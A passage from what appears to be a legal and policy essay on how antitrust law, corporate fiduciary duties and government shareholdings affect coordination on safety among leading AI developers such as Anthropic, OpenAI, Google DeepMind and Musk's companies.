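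The case shows the legal risk for investors who want AI developers to slow down. A diversified fund may want to protect its other holdings from a disaster, but under the states' theory, that motive is no defence if the fund restricts output. Funds that agreed among themselves to press Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX for later releases could face claims under both laws. A fund that made the request alone would avoid most of the risk under section 1 but could still lose the investment exemption. Pressing for better tests or a stronger safety committee would carry much less legal risk than asking for fewer models.

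Coal differs from AI in ways that would matter in court. A ton of coal is much the same whoever mines it, so a cut in output raises the price fairly directly, but delaying an AI model may make it a better product. Founders or a foundation also control the leading AI developers, so funds would find these developers harder to influence than the coal companies, which had no such owner.

### Does the law favour mergers?

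Antitrust law lets two laboratories under one parent company agree on anything, but it forbids separate laboratories from even setting a common release date. Critics have long complained about this difference. Sanjukta Paul argued in *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020) that the law permits coordination inside large companies and forbids it between smaller independent ones. By this argument, the law gives AI developers who want to coordinate on safety a reason to merge.

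Merging to get that care would also end price competition between the two companies, and a merger is hard to undo. An agreement that covered only the pace of development would leave the companies free to compete on price. It could also expire when the danger had passed and include more companies. In Gan's model, a common rule for three racing developers lowers the chance of catastrophe much more than a merger that leaves two of them racing.

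Merger law leaves the leading developers little room to merge with each other, since a merger between two of them would probably raise concentration well past the level at which US authorities presume harm. The law is less of an obstacle when the target is small, as DeepMind was when Google bought it in 2014. The bias towards mergers is therefore strongest when a developer is new, before anyone can tell whether that developer will matter for safety.

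There are reasons to treat mergers differently from agreements between rivals. Authorities can examine a merger before it happens, and the merged company may save money by combining its staff and computers. An agreement between rivals offers fewer savings, and talks that begin with safety can move on to prices without outsiders noticing. Each rival also has an incentive to break the agreement in secret, which a parent company can prevent more easily among its subsidiaries.

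A law that set the pace of development for everyone would avoid both problems, because companies would not need an agreement or a common owner to follow it. It would also bind developers who refused to join a voluntary pause. Until such a law exists, a narrow exemption with a time limit and a public record would probably be better than leaving mergers as the only lawful way to coordinate. Ferguson's objection would be weaker if the exemption let companies limit only their own development and gave them no say over the rules for newcomers.

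Partial ownership does the least to help developers coordinate on safety. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic gives Google some reason to compete less hard, as a merger would, but it does not give the two companies the freedom to plan a pause together that they would have under a single parent company.

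## Duties of a shared owner and limits on its power

Unlike competition law, company law restrains a shared owner by protecting each company from its own directors and controlling shareholders. Directors must act in the interest of the company they serve, even when one person controls several companies. They may not give weight to a rival's profit just because a large shareholder owns part of the rival. Alphabet's directors may consider its stake in Anthropic, since Alphabet owns the shares, but Anthropic's directors may not favour Google in return.

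These duties matter much less inside a wholly owned group. The directors of a wholly owned subsidiary may generally run it for the parent's benefit as long as it can pay its debts. SpaceX can therefore move engineers freely between Cursor and SpaceXAI. Moving engineers from Tesla to SpaceX is different, because Tesla has other owners who would lose from the move.

### Loyalty and business opportunities

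Delaware's courts developed most of the American rules, and nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 are still Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Directors and officers must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). A controlling shareholder also owes a duty of loyalty.

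Someone who serves two companies owes this duty in full to both. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of the industrial company UOP also worked for its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's data to calculate that the remaining shares would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24, and did not tell UOP's other directors. Signal paid $21 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court found the deal unfair to UOP's other shareholders.

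The duty of loyalty also covers business opportunities. Charles Guth ran Loft, a chain of sweet shops, when he acquired the bankrupt Pepsi-Cola business for himself in 1931 and built it up with Loft's money, premises and staff. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the court ordered him to give Loft his Pepsi shares. Delaware courts now ask whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest in it or reason to expect it, and whether taking it put the director in conflict with the company. Since 2000, Delaware companies have been able to give up their claim to certain kinds of opportunity in advance. Venture-capital firms often ask for this so that their partners can sit on several boards.

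### Deals between companies with the same controller

A controller who owns a larger share of one company than of another gains by moving value to the first. Delaware courts therefore traditionally reviewed deals between such companies for "entire fairness", which requires the defendants to prove that both the price and the negotiations were fair. To avoid this review, a controller generally needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders.

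Senate Bill 21, which Delaware passed in March 2025, made such deals easier to defend. Either form of approval is now enough, except when the controller is taking the company private, which still requires both. The law also narrowed the definition of a controller to a shareholder with a majority of the votes, the right to elect a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with the power to manage the company.

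That definition would have excluded Musk at Tesla. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled his 2018 pay award and found that he controlled Tesla for that deal, although he owned only 21.9%. The court cited his "superstar" status and his ties to the directors, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law At An Inflection Point*. The state's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 because nobody could return Musk's years of work, but it did not decide whether he was a controller. The older approach seems to describe Tesla more accurately, but the new one is easier for companies to predict.

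### Texas and Nevada

SpaceX and Tesla moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law presumes that directors and officers of listed companies act in good faith and in the company's interest. A shareholder who sues them must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The Texas rule covers claims of both carelessness and disloyalty, whereas Delaware companies can protect directors from damages only for carelessness.

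Texas also lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf. In March 2026 a federal court applied this rule to an investor with 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). SpaceX and Tesla have adopted the 3% threshold. Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger* gives SpaceX's value as $1.9 trillion, so a 3% stake would cost about $57 billion. Alphabet, a competitor, owns a little over 4% of SpaceX, which makes it one of the few shareholders that could sue Musk on SpaceX's behalf without joining other shareholders.

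SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a charter that lets Musk own and run competing businesses and gives up the company's claim to certain opportunities that come to him. Shareholders must bring their disputes to the Texas Business Court and waive jury trials and class actions. A claim like Loft's against Guth would therefore be very hard to bring at SpaceX.

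Musk could also reduce his stake and keep his power. The holders of Class B shares elect 51% of the board as long as one Class B share exists, so Musk needs only a majority of whatever Class B shares remain. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, a governance critique on EIN Presswire, warns that this could leave him in control with a small share of the profits. He would then have more reason to favour any company in which he held a larger stake.

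In Nevada, where Musk founded xAI, directors and officers are liable for damages only if a breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Under a 2025 amendment, a controlling shareholder's only duty is not to use undue influence to make directors or officers breach their own duties. Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, moved to Nevada in 2024.

### The Tesla shareholders' suit over xAI

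On 13 June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware, alleging that Musk built xAI at Tesla's expense and that the directors let him. The suit is derivative, meaning that the shareholders are suing on Tesla's behalf and any money recovered would go to Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) quotes the complaint, which calls it "preposterous" that the head of a large company could start a competitor and divert talent to it.

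The first claim concerns the opportunity to build xAI. KJK's *Cleveland Retirement Fund Sues Elon Musk for Stealing AI Assets from Tesla* (2024) notes that Musk had often called Tesla an AI company. Yet he founded xAI as a separate business in March 2023, when Tesla had more than $20 billion in cash and short-term investments and could have paid for the work itself. The shareholders also object to Musk's public statement in January 2024 that he would rather build AI outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. Electrek (2024) describes this as a threat, and a director who withholds a project to gain more power has a conflict of interest with the company.

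The other claims concern what xAI took from Tesla. According to ForkLog, the complaint cites at least 11 employees who moved to xAI and alleges that xAI got access to Tesla's AI data. It also covers the Nvidia chips that Musk redirected to X. The shareholders want damages and want Musk to give up his equity in xAI, according to gamestartup's *Tesla investors sue Elon Musk for diverting carmaker's resources to xAI* (2024). That equity became SpaceX stock in February 2026.

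Musk has publicly answered that one engineer would otherwise have joined OpenAI and that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips. If so, Tesla lost little, which would reduce any damages. But a Delaware court can make a disloyal director give up a profit even if the company lost nothing, so the claim to Musk's equity could still succeed.

A better defence to that claim would be that a chatbot was a different business from Tesla's AI for cars and robots. The two businesses became less distinct when Tesla put Grok in its cars in 2025 and later invested in xAI, but a court would have to judge the opportunity as it stood in 2023.

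No court has ruled on these arguments. In April 2024, Tesla announced that it planned to move to Texas and require shareholders to file derivative suits there. Its shareholders approved the move a few hours after the pension fund sued. On 13 April 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the xAI suit and two others under the new filing rule. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"* (2026) explains that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court, and that these shareholders knew of the planned change before they sued. The rule changes where they can sue, but Delaware law still governs what Musk owed Tesla in 2023, as A&O Shearman's *Court Enforces Texas Forum Selection Bylaw Retroactively* (2026) notes.

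The shareholders appealed in May, and in September they urged the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in Delaware (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*). The appeal is apparently still pending. If the shareholders lose, the 3% rule could end the suit in Texas. Bloomberg Law reported that only Musk owns that much of Tesla, though the large index-fund groups also hold more than 3% across their many funds. Those groups rarely bring such cases.

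In April it was unclear whether the 3% rule would apply to a suit that began before Tesla adopted it. Christine Hurt, a law professor, pointed out that nobody proposed the threshold until almost a year after the shareholders sued. A later ruling weakens the shareholders' position. *Coinbase Ruling Showcases A Texas Reincorporation Benefit* (Cooper, Hanft and Talarides, 2026) reports that on 2 October the Texas Business Court held, in a case against Coinbase, that Texas law decides who may sue on behalf of a Texas company, even over events from when it was incorporated in Delaware.

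A merger with SpaceX could also end the suit. The claim belongs to Tesla, and shareholders who exchange their shares in a merger usually lose the right to pursue it. SpaceX, which Musk controls, would then decide whether to continue a claim against him. The Tesla directors negotiating the merger should therefore ask for payment for the claim.

### Who can sue over safety?

A member of the public who fears a dangerous model can't sue a developer's directors for breach of these duties, because directors owe the duties to the company and generally only the company or its shareholders can enforce them. Members of the public may have other claims, but usually only after a model has injured them.

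Shareholders can do a little more about safety. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the main risks of their business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, with the money going to Boeing rather than the victims' families. An AI developer's board probably needs regular reports on dangerous capabilities to meet this duty, but a board that gets them can still accept a great deal of risk.

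Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status gives directors a defence if they delay a profitable model, but the public has no right under it to force a delay.

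Investors in a listed Delaware public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit with other interests only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million buys about 20,600 shares. Such a suit is therefore far easier to bring at Anthropic than any derivative suit at SpaceX. However, judges are unlikely to overrule an informed and honest decision. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and dropped the status in 2024.

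### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power between two groups that can act without Amazon's or Google's consent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board through its Class T shares. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share. According to Anthropic, that share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class of shares earns profits.

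The 50.1% share of the vote is fixed, so investors cannot dilute it. If Amazon sold its whole stake to pension funds, the non-voting shares would gain votes, but those votes would only split the remaining 49.9% among more shareholders.

The Trust has the right to choose most directors, but thezvi points out that the founders can overrule it if employees agree. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who will not keep all the gains from a faster release. But the employees and founders also build the models, and may be too confident in their own work. Once enough founders leave, their special share expires and the Trust becomes more powerful.

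Anthropic's chief executive can delay a model, as Dario Amodei did in November 2026, and the board can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. Amazon could object and refuse to invest more, but it has no vote. Its main leverage is that Anthropic needs Amazon's data centres.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can at any time remove the directors it appoints to the board of OpenAI's operating company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or block its release. These powers were among the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. On questions of safety, the operating company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. This duty is stricter than the usual one for directors of public benefit corporations, who must balance the two. Public officials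 have some power to enforce the stricter duty.

The Foundation's directors may be less independent of the operating company than the structure implies. Under the 2025 terms, most of them also sat on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, was an exception and attended that board's meetings only as an observer. The directors also choose their own successors, so outsiders cannot easily replace a weak committee. And the committee can stop only the releases it knows about, which was a problem for the earlier joint board with Microsoft.

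Microsoft cannot remove any of these directors, but November 2023 showed how much pressure an investor can apply without votes. The non-profit's board used its full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but he returned within five days with the support of Microsoft and most employees. The same could happen at Anthropic if its Trust tried to remove Amodei. A board that wants to enforce a delay needs enough support among employees as well as the legal right.

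### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind tried to limit Google's power over it. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, until Google ended the talks in spring 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that the founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

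DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. Google owned all the shares and paid for the research, and in 2019 it had waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Anthropic obtained its limits while it was independent and investors were competing to fund it. A developer that wants to restrain its owner therefore has a much better chance before the sale.

The table includes SpaceX as an example of a developer whose controller faces almost no such limits.

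| Developer | Who can delay a release | Who can remove that person | If the main investor objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The board dismisses the chief executive; the Trust removes most directors | Amazon has no vote, but can press through contracts and funding |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | The board dismisses the chief executive; the Foundation removes directors and chooses the committee | Microsoft cannot replace directors, but can press through contracts or offer staff jobs |
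| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis or Alphabet's management | Alphabet | Alphabet has the final say |
| SpaceX | Musk | Class B shareholders, in practice Musk | Musk is the main investor |

### Recusal and the Tesla merger talks

Companies also use recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. It works best for a single decision that others can make without that person. A merger of Tesla and SpaceX should be such a decision. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* lists the directors on the two negotiating committees: Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX, and Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla. On 3 December 2026, Denholm told Tesla's shareholders that the committees had made progress but had not reached agreement.

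Musk has withdrawn from the talks and compared them to a "kabuki dance", but SpaceX has said that any deal needs his approval, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). The committees therefore have to guess what he would accept. All five directors have long-standing ties to him, according to Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, a summary of a Financial Times report. One person close to the talks said it was naive to think a deal could happen without his involvement.

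The Tesla vote only partly protects the other shareholders. According to International Business Times UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees*, the merger needs half of all outstanding shares, rather than a majority of the shareholders without a conflict of interest. If Musk votes his 20% in favour, the deal needs another 30% of the company, which is only 37.5% of the shares he does not own. It could therefore pass without the support of most other shareholders.

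Recusal is much less effective when two companies compete every day. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, used to leave Apple's board meetings when the directors discussed the iPhone. He resigned in 2009 because Google had entered so many of Apple's businesses that he would have had to miss more of each meeting. Musk can't stay out of every decision about AI at Tesla while he runs the company.

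### Information barriers and investors' rights

When an investment firm sets up an information barrier between the partners handling two rivals, it usually keeps separate files and bans the partners from discussing the companies. The barrier fails if someone above both teams sees everything. A venture-capital partner who approves all large investments may need to read both teams' reports, and no barrier can separate what Musk learns at Tesla from what he knows at SpaceX. People who move from one team to the other also take their knowledge with them.

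Companies can instead limit the information an investor receives. Contracts often give start-up investors the right to regular financial statements and budgets but let the company withhold them from competitors. The definition of a competitor is very important because it may not cover a fund that owns part of a rival. Shareholders of Delaware corporations also have a legal right to inspect records for a proper purpose, but SB 21 mostly limited this right to formal documents such as board minutes.

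A shared owner can get around these limits through a board seat. Directors need broad access to information, and Delaware courts have generally accepted that an investor's representative on a board may share what they learn with the investor. A company can prevent this by agreement or by forming a committee without that director. Supply contracts can also give an owner information. Amazon learns a good deal about Anthropic's business as its cloud provider, without needing a board seat.

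### Letting safety findings through

An information barrier that protects competition can also block a safety warning. Suppose a fund has invested in two developers, and its representative on the first developer's board learns that a common training method, which the second developer uses, leaves models open to a dangerous attack. The representative owes the first developer confidentiality and may not warn the second without permission. A strict barrier inside the fund would also stop the warning.

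The first developer can give permission, but its directors need a reason that serves their own company. In the earlier example of a flaw in a competitor's model, a private warning cost the tester's company more than it saved, but an owner of both companies would have gained. Directors who sent the warning only to please that owner would be disloyal. They could send it because they thought an accident would bring stricter regulation or damage trust in all AI, and a court would rarely question that judgement. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also justify the warning as a way to protect people who might otherwise be harmed.

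It would be better to agree on an exception before anyone finds a flaw. Each developer could name a few safety staff, with no part in pricing or product plans, who may exchange attack methods and repairs but must record what they send. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already limits how members may use such information. An investor's own barrier could have a similar exception that lets its staff report a danger to the developer's safety team but not contact the rival themselves.

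Some safety findings are also commercial secrets, such as a report that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen. Developers could tell each other how an attack works and how to fix the weakness, but send the full results only to a government testing body or an independent evaluator. A rival would then learn enough to protect its own model, though it might not understand how serious the danger was.

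## Governments as owners of several AI developers

Governments own shares in AI developers too, and their interests differ from those of funds and technology companies. If a model causes a disaster, a private owner can lose only what it invested, while a government also has to pay for hospitals and repairs and loses tax revenue. Governments also write the rules that developers follow and buy their products. They may care more about staying ahead of another country than about profit.

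The earlier example was a model with $10 billion in profit, $20 billion in benefits to customers and a possible $90 billion disaster. A developer that had to pay only $10 billion of the damage would expect to gain from releasing it at any risk of disaster below 100%. A government that counted everyone's gains and losses would release it only if the risk were below a third.

That applies only to a government whose own people would suffer most of the harm. The United Arab Emirates has about 0.13% of the world's population. If it owned 1.6% of the developer and had a proportionate share of the customers and the damage, it would gain $186 million from a release and lose $117 million in a disaster, so it would favour release however likely the disaster was. A small state that invests abroad can have much the same incentives as a private fund.

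### Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore

The main example is MGX, which the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and that MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. In the first three months of 2026, MGX joined a $20 billion funding round at xAI and co-led rounds of $30 billion at Anthropic and $122 billion at OpenAI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. MGX's $49 billion fund includes money from outside institutions. Those investors want a return, which limits how much profit MGX can give up for national aims.

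*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's gain from Anthropic's stock-market listing at $20 billion. At the first-day closing price, that implies a holding of at least 1.6% of the outstanding shares. If these are Class A shares, they carry a little over 1% of the votes on general matters and no vote on the directors whom Anthropic's Trust elects. MGX probably has even less formal power at OpenAI, which the Foundation controls, and at SpaceX, which Musk controls. Its contracts with those two companies are not public and may give it rights to information.

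MGX's influence is more likely to come from money it has not yet invested. It plans to spend about $10 billion a year. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national-security and moral grounds, but later reversed that position. In a 2025 staff memo published by Wired, Dario Amodei acknowledged that the implicit promise of future investment could give such investors soft power. Anthropic depends less on any one investor now that it can sell shares to the public, an option OpenAI does not yet have.

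MGX could also pass information between rivals. Varghese describes its board reviewing competing developers at a single meeting, and information barriers below board level would not prevent this.

Qatar's state fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's state fund, has also invested in xAI. Singapore's GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic's prospectus does not list GIC as a significant shareholder, so its stake is probably below 5%.

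Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on average, including shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, and publishes its votes before shareholder meetings. It may own at most 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

### The American proposals

The US government has announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but the idea of taking one has supporters in both parties and at OpenAI. Sam Altman first raised it with the Trump administration in early 2025. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $42.6 billion. Under the proposal, other leading developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would give the same share, and one public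 fund would hold all the stakes. The reported terms don't specify whether the shares would carry voting rights.

It is unclear whether the other companies would agree. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* says the deal would probably need an act of Congress.

President Trump has spoken favourably of a public stake without setting terms. In June 2026 he described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled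 out nationalising the developers but answered "I might" when asked about buying shares, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Trump's model is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, funded by grants already awarded to the company and by a defence programme. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Trump told his interviewers that the stake had made about $60 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value reached as much as $61 billion and then fell to roughly $41 billion, which would be a gain of about $32 billion.

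Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June, would go much further. It would require every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned 50% of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would halve every existing owner's percentage stake. The bill covers AI chips, data centres and advanced robotics as well as models.

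A seven-member commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as it could with those votes. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. According to TAG24, the bill has virtually no chance of passing.

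The bill would give the Treasury half of every class of shares, so Anthropic's Trust could no longer elect most of the board on its own. AI businesses would have 90 days to separate from all other business, and no company in another line of business could hold one. Read literally, these rules would force Alphabet to give up Google DeepMind, and both Alphabet and Amazon to give up their shares in Anthropic. The bill would therefore replace the main private cross-holdings with a single public owner.

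Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, and the other shareholders would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. The entire S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024, and Anthropic was still making losses in 2026, so each American would probably get much less than $1,000 a year at first.

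### Bostrom's open global investment model

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggests a way to spread ownership without a large state fund. Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence under the laws of a host country, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy the companies' shares. Bostrom compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and a joint international laboratory like CERN. The model would be quicker to set up than an international laboratory because stock markets and company law already exist. Countries that owned part of the leading developer would also have less reason to fear it.

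The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have put part of this into practice, though their public shares give holders little power and people without savings cannot buy them. Foreign investors also have to trust the host country not to take or dilute their shares, which Sanders's bill would do. If the same investors bought into every developer, they would create common ownership on a very large scale, but this would change the developers' behaviour little while founders and foundations kept control.

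### Would a public owner soften competition?

A 5% public stake in each developer would probably have little effect on competition, for the same reason. A 50% stake would have a much larger effect. Suppose the commission owns half of two rivals, and a different group of private investors controls the other half of each. Each rival then gives the other's profit a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. In the earlier two-firm market, this raises the price by about 29%. If many small shareholders own the private half instead, the weight is close to 1.

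A government may not want higher prices, since many of the customers are its own voters. Sanders's bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competitors. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that this ban would be hard to enforce when the directors at every company have the same goals. The objection is good, but the Forum overstates its case when it calls common ownership generally illegal. The law it cites bans shared directors, not common ownership itself, and might not bind the commission anyway. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because it was part of the federal government.

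Governments have more reason to soften competition abroad, because foreign customers don't vote in their elections. China's central government owned two large train makers, CSR and CNR, which kept undercutting each other in foreign tenders. According to Chinese press reports, CNR asked for $2.39 million a carriage in Argentina in 2013, while CSR asked for $1.27 million. The government merged them in 2015, partly to stop this undercutting. Common ownership let the state end the rivalry when it chose, even though it had not made the managers cooperate.

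In the American bank rescue of 2008, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks, mostly through non-voting preferred shares. In *Did TARP Banks Get Competitive Advantages?* (2015), Allen Berger and Raluca Roman compared these banks with others before and after the rescue. The banks that got the money gained market share and market power, apparently because people thought them safer. This suggests that public investment helps the companies that receive it compete with those that don't. But it is weak evidence that public ownership itself softened competition, because the gains were mainly or entirely among banks that repaid the government early.

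### Contracts and regulation

A government that owns part of one supplier may treat the others unfairly. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared such a government to a referee with a stake in the teams, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, cited in the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns stock in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price.

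Whether a government saves money by buying from a supplier it partly owns depends partly on the size of its stake. Suppose that supplier bids $105 million, of which $20 million would be profit, and its competitor bids $100 million. With a 10% stake, the government gets back $2 million of the profit, which does not cover the extra $5 million. With a 50% stake, it gets back $10 million, so the higher bid is cheaper for taxpayers. Even with a small stake, officials may favour the supplier because they want their investment to look successful.

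Politics can also affect which companies get the investment. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) found that, among banks that applied for the 2008 rescue money, politically connected ones were more likely to get it, and the investments in those banks did worse. The Senate Armed Services Committee cited a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" in explaining why Pentagon officials who handle such deals need clearer ethics rules.

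Altman's proposal and Sanders's bill would reduce favouritism among the leading developers, because the government would own the same share of each. But the government would then gain when those developers did better than a foreign competitor or a start-up too small for the fund.

Ownership could also affect regulation. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that a stake in Nvidia could complicate the government's decisions on export controls, which affect the company's foreign sales. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. The government owned no shares in Anthropic when it ordered the company to restrict its best models in June. A 5% stake would have been worth about $48 billion at Anthropic's valuation that spring. If every citizen received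 a dividend from such a stake, a similar order would be harder to defend to voters.

### Safety tests

Supporters argue that a public owner would make developers more careful. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. In the earlier race example, two developers could both choose care once each gave the other's profit a weight of about 0.45, and a public half-share in both could be enough to produce that weight. The commission's directors could also see test results before a model's release.

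However, the bill's ban on coordination might prevent the commission from using its votes to stop a race. It could probably ask each developer to run the same safety tests, but voting for all of them to pause at the same time would coordinate how they compete. The government also doesn't need shares to demand tests or stop a release, as its June order to Anthropic showed.

Regulators may be more lenient towards publicly owned companies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared thousands of public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. Public water utilities had on average 14% more health violations than private ones. Public power plants and hospitals were about 20% more likely to commit serious air-pollution violations and about 20% less likely to be punished for them. Local governments owned many of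 these facilities, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules. Regulators may be more tempted to be lenient when the same government owns and regulates a company.

A government that wants to develop AI before its rivals may also prefer speed. In September, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development and cited competition with China, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A government with that view could use its shareholder votes to oppose a delay. A fund that had promised annual payments to every citizen would have a further reason to want early profits.

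### Political power

Government shareholdings usually outlast the administration that acquired them. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how to use stakes in private companies for their own goals, with the 2028 election in view. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired or sought a stake, though 22 of those deals had only been announced. DeHaven says the administration has done this without congressional approval.

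A president who controlled the votes in every leading developer could influence who ran them and what their models told the public. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by limiting each party to four commissioners, allowing the president to dismiss commissioners only for serious failings, and requiring the commission to publish its votes. Courts may strike down these protections. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits on dismissal at two federal agencies, though each had a single head rather than a commission. Abu Dhabi's MGX has no comparable separation from the government, as its chairman is also the national security adviser.

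Sanders's best reply is that a few people, such as Musk and Anthropic's founders, already have this power and the public cannot vote them out. But giving the votes to a government that already regulates these companies would concentrate power in another way. A public fund with non-voting shares would give citizens part of the profits with much less of this danger. The fund would still gain when developers earned more, so the officials who judge whether a model is safe should not manage it.
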